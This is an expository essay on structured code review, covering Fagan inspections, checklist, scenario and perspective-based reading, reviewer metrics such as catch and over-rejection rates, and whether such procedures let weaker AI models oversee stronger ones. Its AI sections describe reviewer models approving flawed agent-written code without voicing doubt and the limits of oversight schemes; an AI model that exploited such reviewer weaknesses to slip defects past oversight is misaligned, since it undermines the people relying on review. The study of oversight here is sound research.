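# Can structured review let weaker models oversee stronger ones?

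## Code inspection, reading techniques and how a reviewer is measured

In code review, someone other than the author examines a program's source code, usually before the code goes into use. The best-known aim is to find defects while they are still easy to fix. Structured review follows a set procedure, such as a checklist, a narrow assignment or a division of the team into roles. Companies have used such procedures since the 1970s, and software engineers have compared them in controlled experiments since the 1990s, with people reviewing other people's work. Now that language models write a great deal of code, can a procedure make a weak reviewer, one less capable than the author at the task, good enough to rely on?

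### Fagan inspection and what replaced it

Michael Fagan moved to software at IBM in 1971 from hardware engineering, where an error in silicon means scrapping the part. Fagan (2002), in *A History of Software Inspections*, recalls that nobody in software paid attention to the effort spent reworking defects, though estimates ran from 30% to 80% of all development work. Over three and a half years, and despite much ridicule, Fagan's team varied the number of inspectors and their roles, measured the results and kept what worked.

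Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes the resulting procedure in five steps. First, the team gets an overview of the design. Each member then studies the design documents alone, using a ranking of the error types found in recent inspections and checklists of clues for spotting them. At the inspection meeting, a "reader", usually the coder, paraphrases the design aloud until the team has covered every piece of logic and taken every branch at least once. The team records errors but does not look for solutions, because Fagan thought a team works best with one objective at a time. The author then fixes the errors in the rework step, and in the follow-up the moderator checks that the author has resolved every issue. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again. Fagan later added a planning step at the start.

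Four people made a good team: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Sessions lasted two hours at most, since teams found fewer errors after that. For systems software the whole process took 90 to 100 person-hours.

Fagan also defined "error detection efficiency" as the number of errors an inspection finds divided by the total in the product before inspection. In a COBOL program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 of 46 errors per thousand statements, or 82%. Unit testing found the other eight, and six months of use turned up no more. Most of the logic errors were omissions. The 82% is best read as an upper estimate, because the total includes only the errors found by then. It also comes from a single program of 4,439 statements.

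*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) recounts later evidence against Fagan's belief that inspectors found most errors in the meeting and prepared mainly to learn the material. Lawrence Votta found in the early 1990s that inspectors caught most defects while preparing alone, and a later comparison of inspections with and without meetings found no significant difference in detection. If inspectors find most defects while reading alone, how they read matters a great deal, so researchers began to study that.

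Industry meanwhile stopped holding review meetings. Open-source projects such as Linux and Apache reviewed patches by email because their contributors could not meet in person. Google built a web-based review tool in 2006, and from 2008 GitHub popularised the pull request, a proposed change that others comment on before it joins the main code. Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) defines the modern practice as informal, tool-based and regular. Sadowski and colleagues' *Modern Code Review* (2018), which draws on the logs of nine million reviewed changes at Google, describes this practice as the norm in both open-source and industrial work.

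The lighter form of review kept the second reader but dropped the moderator and the assigned roles. It seems to find fewer defects than its users hope. Developers and managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that finding defects was their main reason for reviewing, but only a small proportion of 570 sampled review comments concerned defects, and those were mostly minor logic errors.

### One function, four ways to read it

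The differences between the reading techniques are easiest to see in an example. Here is an invented C function, with its specification as a comment.

```c
/* Return the mean of the n readings in r. Skip readings of -1,
   which mark a failed sensor. If every sensor failed, return -1. */
double mean_reading(int r[], int n) {
    int sum = 0, count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) {
        if (r[i] != -1) {
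            sum += r[i];
            count++;
        }
    }
    return sum / count;
}
```

The loop runs one step too far and reads past the end of the array (`<=` should be `<`). The function has two other defects. Dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction, so the mean of 3 and 4 comes out as 3. The function also doesn't handle the case where every sensor failed, so it divides by zero instead of returning −1. A defect like this last one, where something is missing, is called an omission.

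In ad hoc reading, the reviewer has only experience as a guide. A seasoned C programmer will probably see the `<=` at once, because the mistake is well known. Whether the same person also considers failed sensors depends on habit and mood, and nobody can tell afterwards what they checked.

Checklist reading adds a list of questions. In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) gave developers at Bosch Telecom a one-page checklist of 27 questions. One of them, "Are the indices of arrays within the specific boundaries?", leads directly to the overrun. Another, on whether variables have the right types, might lead a careful reader to the lost fraction. The all-failed case will come up only if the list's writer thought of something like it. Laitenberger and colleagues object that checklists are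 based on past defects and so steer reviewers away from new kinds, that they seldom explain how to answer their own questions, and that they leave no record of the analysis. Each reviewer also has to check everything and may be overwhelmed by detail.

Scenario reading replaces the general checklist with a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect, and different reviewers get different classes. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta wrote three such procedures for requirements documents: one for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions and one for missing or ambiguous functions. In the example, the reviewer assigned to missing functions would list the possible situations (all sensors working, some failed, all failed), write down what the function returns in each, and find that it has no valid answer when all sensors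 have failed. The reviewer assigned to data types would note the permitted range of every variable and see that `i` can reach `n` and that the function returns a whole number where the specification calls for a mean. Narrow assignments reduce coverage. Porter and Votta estimated that their scenarios together addressed only about half the faults that their checklist did.

Perspective-based reading is a form of scenario reading in which each reviewer takes the role of one user of the document and builds what that user would need. Reviewers at Bosch used two perspectives. The code analyst describes what the code does, working from the code alone, and then compares the description with the specification. For the example, the description might be "adds up `r[0]` to `r[n]`, skipping −1, and returns the quotient without its fraction". The comparison would show that the code includes one reading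 too many, loses the fraction and has no special case for failure. The tester makes up inputs and traces them through the code by hand, checking that readings of 3 and 4 give 3.5 and that two failed sensors give −1.

This function is so short that both readers could find all three defects. In a longer module, a reader using one perspective is likely to find some defects and miss others. Laitenberger and colleagues therefore expected perspective-based reading to outperform checklists when a team pooled its findings, but not necessarily when comparing one reader with another. Perspective-based reading also produces a description or a set of test cases that a third person can inspect.

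### Why AI raises the question

Fagan's inspectors were colleagues of the code's author, and the moderator had to be a competent programmer. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that this arrangement no longer works with coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands and tests. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code with subtle errors, and the human reviewer approves it because it looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too long. Agents also increase the volume of changes, while people have no more hours to read them. This is a position paper with no new data, and its claim that human review has become a rubber stamp rests more on argument than on measurement.

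The bottleneck is less controversial than the remedy. Kamalı and colleagues start from it too, and cite research in which AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human-written ones. They also cite a finding that reviewers with AI assistance raised more low-severity issues but no additional high-severity ones. As a remedy, Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change, and call in a person only when the agent is unsure or the risk is high. Kamalı and colleagues would instead keep people at the main decision points, supervising specialised agents.

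A reviewer, whether a person or an agent, may well be weaker than the model being reviewed. The person making the decision may know less than the model about the library or algorithm in question. Monperrus concedes that an agent checking the output of its own model family may share the blind spots that produced the error. But if the strongest model available wrote the code, a reviewer from another family will usually be weaker. Cost also favours weaker reviewers, since it is tempting to have a cheap model read every change. Supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully judge is the problem AI safety researchers call scalable oversight. This discussion covers honest mistakes and leaves aside the harder case of an author that hides flaws on purpose.

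### Measuring a reviewer

The inspection experiments mostly report a detection rate, the share of a document's known defects that a reviewer or team identifies. This measure derives from Fagan's formula. Porter and Votta calculated it for two specifications, one with 42 known faults and the other with 26, all of which had occurred naturally. Missing a defect that nobody has ever found doesn't lower anyone's score, because the rate counts only known defects.

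When a reviewer must accept or reject a whole piece of work, the corresponding measure is the catch rate, which is the share of defective pieces that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer can have a high catch rate and a low detection rate. Someone who notices only the overrun in the function above has a detection rate of one in three, but rejecting the function still counts as a full catch. If the author then fixes only the overrun, the resubmitted function still has two defects.

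A worse weakness of the catch rate is that a reviewer can raise it by rejecting more of everything. Measuring a reviewer therefore also requires its over-rejection rate, the share of sound pieces it rejects. Suppose 100 patches (small changes to a program) arrive, 30 of them defective, and the reviewer's catch rate is 70%. It rejects 21 of the defective patches and accepts 9. The share of accepted patches that are defective then depends on how many of the 70 sound patches it also accepts.

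| | No review | 20% over-rejection | 60% over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective patches accepted | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Sound patches accepted | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Sound patches rejected | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| Defective share of accepted patches | 30% | 14% | 24% |

Both reviewers have the same catch rate. With 20% over-rejection, 9 of the 65 accepted patches are defective, less than half the share without review. With 60% over-rejection, 9 of the 37 accepted patches are defective, which is only a little below the share without review. The second reviewer also rejects most of the sound patches, and two of every three of its rejections are false alarms.

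If $c$ is the catch rate and $o$ the over-rejection rate, review multiplies the ratio of defective to sound work by $(1-c)/(1-o)$. This factor is 0.375 for the better reviewer here and 0.75 for the worse. When $c$ and $o$ are equal, the factor is 1 and review leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, a reviewer who rejects 70% of patches at random will, on average, have a catch rate and an over-rejection rate of 70%.

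A reviewer may be allowed to abstain when it cannot decide whether to accept or reject a patch. Monperrus wants reviewer agents trained to do this, because a person who is unsure about a change will typically say so, while a model may approve it without mentioning any doubt. Suppose the better reviewer in the earlier example abstains on 15 of the 65 patches it would have accepted, 5 defective and 10 sound. It now accepts 50 patches, of which 4 (8%) are defective, and its catch rate and over-rejection are unchanged. But somebody else must judge the 15 patches it abstained on, and a reviewer that abstained on everything difficult would look excellent on the rest. The share of abstentions should therefore be reported alongside catch rate and over-rejection.

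We can call a reviewer adequate if, for known classes of defect, the work it accepts is much safer than unreviewed work and it doesn't reject too much sound work. Both thresholds depend on the use. A drop from 30% to 14% may be worthwhile in an internal tool but far too small in a braking system, and a needless rejection matters less when the author is a model that can try again in minutes than when it is a person who loses a day. The classes of defect need to be specified because an average catch rate can mislead. A reviewer that caught every array overrun but no omissions could have a high catch rate on patches full of overruns, yet it would have missed most of the logic errors in the Aetna program.

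## The view that a good procedure can make up for a reviewer's limits

One view is that weak reviewers miss defects mainly because their task is badly designed. Someone asked to find problems in a long document has to work out what to look for and how, which takes expertise that a weak reviewer lacks. But an expert can make those decisions in advance and write them into a procedure, so that the reviewer needs only enough skill to carry out each step. If this is right, an organisation can make its reviews adequate without finding better reviewers.

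### Active design reviews

David Parnas and David Weiss worked out an early version of this idea at the US Naval Research Laboratory, which was redeveloping the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes how design reviews usually went. The reviewers, many of them administrators with no training in software development, received a mass of documents three or four weeks ahead and read what they could. The designers gave a tutorial, and a round-table discussion then produced a list of suggestions.

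Parnas and Weiss thought such reviews shallow and blamed the way people organised them. Nobody was responsible for any particular part of the design, so nobody examined any part closely. Specialists in one aspect of the system had to judge all of it. Anyone who felt out of their depth could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

In an active design review, the designers ask the reviewers questions that they can answer only by studying the documents closely. Each reviewer gets a specialised questionnaire, and the organisers decide what expertise each questionnaire requires before they choose the reviewers. In the review of the software that handled the aircraft's devices, one reviewer checked whether every stated assumption about a device would also hold for a likely replacement. Another checked whether the assumptions were consistent with the descriptions of the functions. Reviewers then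 discussed their answers with the designers in meetings of two to four people.

Written assumptions are a large part of how the procedure makes up for a reviewer's limits. One routine in the flight program reported whether the system was in a given mode, which is useful only if the software can always determine the mode. A reviewer could easily overlook that when reading the routine's description. Parnas and Weiss therefore had the designers list such assumptions separately, for example that the system is always in at least one mode and that it changes mode instantaneously. The list duplicates information in the rest of the design, so a reviewer can find errors by comparing the two. People who don't program can also read the list, and someone who couldn't judge the whole module may still know whether the system can be between modes.

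Clements (2000), in *Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs*, sets ordinary review questions beside active instructions. Some of the pairs, slightly reworded ("program" here means a routine that other software can call):

| Conventional question | Active instruction |
|---|---|
| Are exceptions defined for every program? | Write down the exceptions that can occur in each program. |
| Are the programs sufficient? | Write some pseudocode that uses the design to do a given task. |
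| Is each program's performance adequately specified? | Write down each program's longest running time and the shared resources it may use. |

A reviewer can answer yes to every question on the left without opening the document, and Clements observes that reviewers often find it easier to give designers the answer the designers want. Responses to the instructions on the right are harder to fake. The instructions also require less skill, because a reviewer who tries to write down the longest running time and can't find it has discovered a defect, even if they wouldn't have recognised it otherwise.

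This approach deals with most of the objections to checklists that Laitenberger and colleagues raise. Written answers leave a record that someone else can check, reviewers get instructions on what to do, and separate questionnaires mean that no reviewer has to check everything. The approach can still miss new kinds of defect, because a questionnaire, like a checklist, covers only what its writer thought of. Parnas and Weiss therefore also asked a few people for overall reviews, in case the designers had left out a question. They report several years of good results but no comparison with conventional reviews.

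### Narrow assignments on requirements documents

Porter and Votta turned the argument into a testable hypothesis. They hypothesized that reviewers with the same general assignment and no particular method will duplicate each other's work in some places and leave gaps in others. Systematic techniques, with a specific and distinct assignment for each reviewer, should leave fewer gaps. With Victor Basili, they first tested this on 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

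Participants worked in teams of three. Each team inspected two requirements documents, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator (24 pages, 42 known faults) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). Members read alone for up to two hours and then met for up to two hours to compile the team's list of faults. In each round a team read ad hoc, used a checklist, or divided three scenarios among its members. Teams that started with scenarios had to keep using them in the second round, because they were unlikely to forget a procedure they had just learned.

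The average share of known faults that each kind of team reported was as follows.

| | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios raised the detection rate from 35% to 51% among students and from 21% to 38% among professionals, averaged over the two documents and with ad hoc and checklist reading combined as the baseline. Students did about as well without the checklist as with it, and professionals did significantly worse with it than with no guidance. Only two professional inspections were done for each combination of method and document, so the individual figures in the lower rows are rough, but the overall effect of the method was significant at the 1% level in both groups.

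The scenarios' success is surprising, given that they addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Basili, Green and colleagues report in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* that scenario readers in the student experiment were no less effective at detecting defects that their scenarios did not address.

The professionals found fewer faults than the students with every method. A likely reason is that most of the specifications used a formal tabular notation that was not standard in industry, while the students were taking a course in formal methods. If so, the professionals were the weaker reviewers on this task, and scenarios raised their detection rate to 38%, slightly above the students' 35% without scenarios. This fits the view that a good procedure can make up for a reviewer's limits, but the result is still far from adequate, since the professional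 teams missed more than three in five of the known faults even with the best method.

There are some reasons for caution about the comparison. Porter and Votta concede that they can't tell whether the teams that used scenarios in both rounds had more natural ability. Laitenberger and colleagues note that two later student experiments did not confirm the advantage, although a meta-analysis of five experiments still favoured scenarios.

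The improvement came from how people read, and the meetings did not make up for poor reading. Porter and Votta compared each team's final list with its members' own notes. They counted a fault as a meeting gain if it first came up at the meeting, and as a meeting loss if a member had found it alone but the team didn't report it. Among professionals, gains averaged 5.0% of the known faults and losses averaged 6.7%. Among students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. The net effect was slightly negative in both groups and not significantly different from zero. Porter and Votta suggest that losses may occur because colleagues talk a reviewer out of a real fault, or because the reviewer forgets it or can't reconstruct it.

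### Perspectives instead of defect classes

Basili and colleagues tried perspective-based reading of requirements documents on software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, using three roles. The designer drew up a high-level design, the user wrote a user's manual, and the tester made up tests. The tester's procedure shows how much guidance this gives. For each requirement, the reader invents one or more tests that would show whether a finished program satisfies it, and meanwhile considers five questions:

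1. Do I have the information to identify the item under test and the criteria for testing it, and can I make up reasonable test cases?
2. Would some other requirement lead me to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Can I be sure that the test will produce the correct value in the correct units?
4. Could the implementer interpret this requirement differently, and would that affect my test?
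5. Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what I know about the application?

A casual reader may accept the invented requirement "sound the alarm when the water is high" without noticing that it doesn't specify a water level. A tester discovers the omission right away, because they have to choose a level for the test.

Twelve developers joined a pilot in November 1994, and 14 others joined the main run in June 1995. On Monday, each read two documents using NASA's usual technique. On Wednesday, each learned one perspective and applied it to two more. Half of the documents were generic (a cash machine and a parking garage), and half came from NASA's own work on flight dynamics. The researchers had planted errors in all of them.

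Basili and colleagues had too few reviewers to get much data from real teams, so they simulated teams instead. They formed every possible team of three, with one reviewer from each perspective in the new condition, counted the defects that at least one member had found, and averaged the counts across teams. To test for significance, they reshuffled the reviewers between the two groups in every possible way and ranked the outcomes. If the technique made no difference, the real grouping would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. For the generic documents in the pilot, the real grouping ranked 61st out of 924, a p-value of 0.066.

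| | Simulated teams: usual → perspectives | p | Individuals: usual → perspectives | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, generic | 44.3% → 52.9% | 0.066 | 20.6% → 24.9% | 0.21 |
| Pilot, NASA | 30.1% → 31.3% | 0.43 | 13.6% → 13.4% | 0.96 |
| 1995, generic | 48.2% → 62.4% | 0.0007 | 24.6% → 32.1% | 0.002 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% → 85.3% | 0.039 | 47.2% → 51.2% | 0.48 |

In 1995 the simulated teams did significantly better on both kinds of document when they used perspectives, but individuals did so only on the generic ones, roughly as Basili and colleagues had expected. They also found that years of experience in the assigned role had little to do with how many defects a reviewer found, which fits the idea that the procedure partly substituted for expertise.

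The main weakness is that everybody used the usual technique first and there was no control group that used it on both days, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Basili and colleagues chose this order because they thought people who had learned perspectives would carry them over into their ordinary reading. The order of the documents probably inflated the improvement too. On the Monday the reviewers read the generic documents last, when they were most likely to be tired. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that this would exaggerate the gain on those documents, which showed the largest gains. On the other hand, the perspectives were compared with a technique that NASA had refined over years and that all the participants knew well.

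### Code, and what the procedure costs

The studies at Bosch Telecom controlled for the order in which developers used the two techniques. Laitenberger and colleagues trained 60 professional developers in three runs of 20, and half of each run started with perspectives and half with the checklist. They tested for effects carrying over from the first technique to the second and found none. They also collected the developers' written descriptions and test cases, which confirmed that the developers had followed the procedure.

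Developers worked in pairs to find defects in six C modules of 375 to 915 lines from Bosch's running systems. An experienced developer, in some cases the module's author, had inserted the kind of defects that testing usually finds but compilers and similar tools don't. Both members of a pair used the checklist in one condition, while in the other, one member read as a code analyst and the other as a tester. The average pair found between 58% and 78% of the defects, depending on the run and the technique.

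The table gives the effect sizes, or differences between the two techniques measured in standard deviations, adjusted because the same pairs used both. All of them favour perspectives. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | First study | First replication | Second replication | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of defects found | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Cost per defect, reading | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
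| Cost per defect, meeting | 2.17 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| Cost per defect, overall | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

Pairs with perspectives found about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points more of the defects in the three runs. Laitenberger and colleagues combine the runs and report p-values of 0.000016 for detection and 0.00012 for overall cost. Those values correspond to two degrees of freedom, but the method the paper describes requires six. Using six gives p-values of about 0.001 and 0.006, which still support the conclusion.

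Reading with a perspective is more demanding. In the first study, people spent 146 minutes reading with a perspective and 115 with the checklist, though the other two runs showed no significant difference. Because the pairs found more defects with perspectives, they still spent less working time per defect, by about 18, 24 and 7 minutes, including meetings. Bosch estimated that finding and fixing a defect in integration testing cost 5,000 German marks, so the extra reading time was a small expense by comparison. The developers reported understanding the code better when they read with a perspective, but 34 of the 60 named the checklist as the easiest technique to use, and only 11 named perspectives.

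Detection rates also varied less between pairs when they used perspectives than when they used the checklist. Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that a more prescriptive procedure removes some of the influence of individual differences. We would expect this if a procedure can make up for a reviewer's limits, since scores should then depend less on who is reading. But the narrower spread alone doesn't show whether the weaker pairs caught up.

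The Bosch studies also used only a checklist for comparison, because the company did not want to pay for 60 people to repeat the informal desk checks they had done before. A checklist may be easy to beat, given how badly the Lucent professionals did with one. Like the two requirements experiments, the Bosch studies scored reviewers only on real defects, so they provide a detection rate but no over-rejection rate.

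### When a narrow assignment pays

Laitenberger and colleagues also work out, with a simple model, when dividing the work should help. Suppose defects fall into two classes and each of two readers specialises in one. A specialist finds a defect of the assigned class with probability $p_H$ and a defect of the other class with the lower probability $p_L$. A checklist reader finds any defect with probability $p$. If the readers work independently, two specialists miss a given defect with probability $(1-p_H)(1-p_L)$ and two checklist readers miss it with probability $(1-p)^2$. The specialists therefore do better when

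$$(1-p_H)(1-p_L) < (1-p)^2.$$

If $p = 0.5$, two checklist readers find 75% of the defects. Specialists with $p_H = 0.8$ and $p_L = 0.12$ find 82%, even though each finds only 12% of the defects outside their assigned half. With $p_H = 0.6$ and $p_L = 0.1$, they find only 64%. If a narrow assignment makes readers neglect other defects, it has to make them considerably better at finding the assigned ones to outperform a checklist. The student experiment looks like the favourable case, in which focusing on one class of defects did not reduce detection of the others, so any gain within that class increased the total found.

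How much the procedure helps a weak reviewer depends almost entirely on $p_H$. The procedure can direct the reviewer to the right line with the right question, but if they still can't tell whether the line is wrong, $p_H$ will be barely higher than $p$. The developers at NASA and Bosch were professionals reading material close to their daily work, so these experiments provide little evidence about reviewers who can't recognize an error when directed to it.

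### Splitting a judgement that is too hard to make

AI safety researchers arrived at a similar idea while asking how people could train a model on tasks whose results they can't judge. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a model, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together do better than the model alone, so the researchers train the model to imitate the combination. They then repeat the process with the improved model, which can take on harder questions. The person never has to evaluate a whole answer that is beyond them.

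The three researchers tried the method on algorithmic problems such as finding shortest paths in a network, with a short program standing in for the person. Around the same time Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied the idea with people and called it factored cognition. It wanted to know whether people could solve a hard problem together if each worked briefly on a small part and never saw the whole.

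Applied to review, the hard question is whether a piece of work is correct. Take the sensor function from the previous section, which loses the fraction when it calculates a mean. Asked for an overall verdict, a weak model may well approve it, because it looks like any number of correct averaging loops. But suppose the model gets these questions one at a time:

- What types do `sum` and `count` have? (Both are whole numbers.)
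- What does C do when it divides one whole number by another? (It drops the fraction.)
- According to the specification, what should the function return? (The mean.)
- Can the mean of whole numbers have a fraction? (Yes.)

All of these are elementary, and together the answers establish the defect. None of the copies answering them needs to have understood the function.

The first of the argument's two premises is that the parts are easier than the whole. In the example, the separate questions are plainly easier to answer, but deciding to ask about types took most of the insight. If only an expert can split up each new piece of work, the weak reviewer saves the expert little effort. The Bosch scenarios are encouraging here because an expert wrote them once, without tailoring them to the company's products, and developers could apply them to any module. Some questions also don't get easier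 when they are divided. Checking that one step of an unfamiliar algorithm preserves some property may take the same grasp of the algorithm as checking the whole.

The second premise is that the answers combine into a sound verdict. Small errors can undermine this even when every question is easy. Suppose a reviewer model answers 20 questions about each patch and rejects the patch if any answer indicates a problem. Each question has an independent 2% chance of raising a false alarm. When a patch has a defect, exactly one question bears on it, and the model answers that question correctly 70% of the time. The model then rejects about 80% of defective patches, some of them only because of false alarms, but it also rejects 33% of sound patches. If two alarms are required, it rejects only 6% of sound patches but catches only 24% of defective ones, because only one question bears on each defect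 and any second alarm must be false. Asking each question several times and taking a majority vote would help if the model's mistakes were random, but a model that misunderstands a question is likely to misunderstand it again.

Reviewers may answer every question correctly and still miss a problem in how the parts work together. If one function correctly returns a height in metres and another correctly processes a height in feet, a reviewer who looks at each separately will approve both. Someone has to think to ask whether the units agree. Parnas and Weiss added overall reviews to catch problems that nobody had written a question about, but an overall review needs a reviewer who can judge the whole design.

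## The view that procedure directs attention but does not supply understanding

A sceptic can accept the good results for scenarios and perspectives and still doubt that a procedure makes a weak reviewer adequate. A procedure can direct a reviewer to the right line, but the reviewer must understand what the work should do and how the code behaves to see that something is wrong there. On the sceptic's view, instructions cannot give this understanding to a reviewer who lacks it.

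Let $a$ be the probability that a reviewer examines the relevant code with the relevant question in mind, and $k$ the probability that the reviewer then recognises the defect. The chance of finding the defect is $a \times k$. If a procedure affects only $a$, it can at most raise $a$ to 1, which makes the detection rate $k$. A strong reviewer with $a = 0.3$ and $k = 0.9$ would go from finding 27% of defects to finding 90%. A weak one with $a = 0.3$ and $k = 0.2$ would go from 6% to 20%. Detection more than triples in both cases, so a researcher could fairly call the procedure a success, but the weak reviewer still misses four defects in five.

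Supporters of active reviews would argue that procedures do affect $k$, since a reviewer who can't write down a routine's longest running time has found a gap without having to recognise it as one. The two sides therefore disagree about how many defects an expert can turn into tasks like this, and how many still depend on what the reviewer knows.

### What a checklist item leaves to the reader

In 1987 Stanley Letovsky described program comprehension as building a mental model with three layers. The specification layer holds the program's goals, and the implementation layer holds its actions and data structures. The annotation layer links each goal to the code that serves it. Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, applied this model to code review. They watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud while reviewing 25 real changes from their own queues.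 The changes ranged from two lines to more than 34,000.

In 23 of the 25 sessions, the reviewers started by gathering context. They read the change's title and description, the issue it was meant to solve and the discussion so far, and in one session out of five they also looked up other changes. This gave them an expectation of what the code should contain, and sometimes an idea of the best solution, and they compared the code with both. One reviewer saw from a title that the change introduced a counter for "lazy loads" (data fetched only when needed) and guessed correctly that the author would count them per request and log the result. Another had agreed on the solution with the author beforehand and only had to check whether the change matched it.

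If experts find problems by noticing that the code differs from what they expected, a typical checklist item provides very little of the knowledge they use. "Are errors handled correctly?" directs the reader to the error handling, but the reader has to know what correct handling would be in this program. Some items require less knowledge. For the Bosch question about array indices, a reader can usually find the array's limits in the code and check the indices against them without knowing what the module is for.

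Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues describe what skilled reviewers do. They observed no novices and did not measure whether reviewers with a fuller mental model found more defects. Supporters of scoped review may find it encouraging that these reviewers narrowed their own assignments when a change was large, by reviewing only certain aspects or by splitting it into chunks. One said it was impossible to fit the whole change into their head. But the reviewers used their own knowledge of the system to choose the chunks. Some started from the core of the change and followed the data from there, which works only for someone who can tell what the core is.

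An invented example shows how a good item can fail. A clinic's web service receives and stores the number of daily doses of a medicine.

```python
ALLOWED = {1, 2, 3}

def set_doses(record, doses):
    """Store the number of daily doses: the integer 1, 2 or 3."""
    if doses not in ALLOWED:
        raise ValueError("doses must be 1, 2 or 3")
    record["doses"] = doses
```

The reviewer's checklist includes the question "Are all inputs validated?" The reviewer answers yes because the function checks `doses`, which comes from outside, against a list of permitted values before storing it, and raises an error for any other value.

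In Python, however, `True` equals 1, so `True in ALLOWED` holds and the function accepts `True`. Suppose a programmer has wired a checkbox on the web form to the wrong field, and the browser sends `true` instead of a number. The function stores `True`, and when the service later sends the record to a pharmacy, the dose field contains `true`. The pharmacy's software may reject the record or misread it.

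The checklist led the reviewer to the one line that matters, with the right question, but the reviewer's honest answer was wrong. A stricter item, "Is the type of every input checked?", might lead someone to ask for the test `isinstance(doses, int)`, but `True` passes this test too, because Python treats truth values as a kind of integer. The question "Could a truth value get through where a number is expected?" would expose the defect, but whoever writes it must already know about the trap, and every language has many such traps. Running the function with `True` as the input would settle the matter, but tracing it by hand, as a reader in the tester's role might, would not help, because the reader would have the same false belief and conclude that the function raises an error.

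Knowing the fact about Python is not quite enough. If the service uses the number only for arithmetic, `True` behaves like 1 and nobody will notice a difference. The defect matters because another system receives the record, and the reviewer can't learn that from the function.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar case from the security researcher Steven Bellovin. A checklist can remind a developer to store passwords only as hashes, scrambled values that a thief can't easily turn back into passwords. But some systems need the original password, for instance so users can prove they know it without sending it over the network. The developer has to choose between that feature and protection against a stolen password file. The right choice depends on the purpose of the system, and the checklist item "hash all passwords" may lead a developer who doesn't understand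 this to choose wrongly.

A reviewer could miss the problem in `set_doses` either because they don't know that `1 == True` or because they know it but didn't think of it while reading. A sharper question would help the second kind of reviewer a great deal, but it would help the first only if it contained the missing fact. How far procedures can make up for a reviewer's weakness depends on which kind is more common, and a detection rate alone isn't enough to determine that.

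### Scenarios and perspectives in other hands

Sceptics also point out that other researchers have not always replicated the gains from elaborate reading techniques. In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) used experimental materials from Porter and Votta's group to compare ad hoc reading, checklists and scenarios. They found no evidence that scenarios improved performance. As in the original experiment, meetings did not raise the detection rate.

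Defenders of scenarios can blame weak results on reviewers who couldn't read the specifications' formal notation or had too little training in the procedure. Lanubile and Visaggio do mention difficulties with the kit that arose from different "cultures and skills". This explanation is plausible, but accepting it concedes much of the sceptic's case, because a procedure that works only for people who can already read the document doesn't replace understanding. It also fits poorly with the results for the Lucent developers, who were probably less familiar with the notation than the students but gained about as much from scenarios.

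The perspective results have had a similar history. The software researcher Derek Jones obtained the raw data of the NASA experiment from Basili and colleagues and published a re-analysis on the blog *The Shape of Code* in 2015. Jones used a regression model that accounted for each reader having reviewed several documents. The share of defects found depended on the kind of document and on whether the reader reviewed it first or second that day, but the reading technique made no noticeable difference.

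The order matters because tiredness probably exaggerated the gain from perspectives on the generic documents, which readers took last on the first day, and hid some of the gain on the NASA documents, which they took last on the second day. If the two distortions are equally large, averaging the two gains removes them. The average gain for an individual reader is then about 2 percentage points in the pilot and about 6 in the 1995 run, without any allowance for practice. Jones suggests that the readers may have had too little time to change their habits. The model also concerns individuals, while Basili and colleagues expected perspectives to help mainly when a team pools its findings, so the re-analysis weakens their case but doesn't settle the question.

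The most systematic evidence on teams is Ciolkowski's (2009) meta-analysis of the available experiments, *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, which found no clear positive effect. On requirements documents, teams using perspectives were more effective than teams reading ad hoc, but less effective than teams using checklists. This counts against elaborate procedures, since a checklist takes much less work to write and learn. The result does not directly contradict the Bosch studies, in which perspectives beat a checklist, because the Bosch developers were reading code. It is harder to reconcile with Porter and Votta's results, where checklists were no better than reading without guidance. Checklists evidently vary a lot, so comparisons with them are hard to interpret without knowing which checklist was used.

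Ciolkowski also found strong indications of researcher bias, meaning that an experiment's outcome depends partly on who runs it. Lech Madeyski and Barbara Kitchenham later corrected and re-analysed the data and published it as *Ciolkowski09ESEM.MetaAnalysis.PBRvsCBRorAR*, a table of 21 results. In the code for the re-analysis, *R/MadeyskiKitchenhamMetaAnalysis.R*, Madeyski includes a study's association with Basili among the factors that might explain why results differ.

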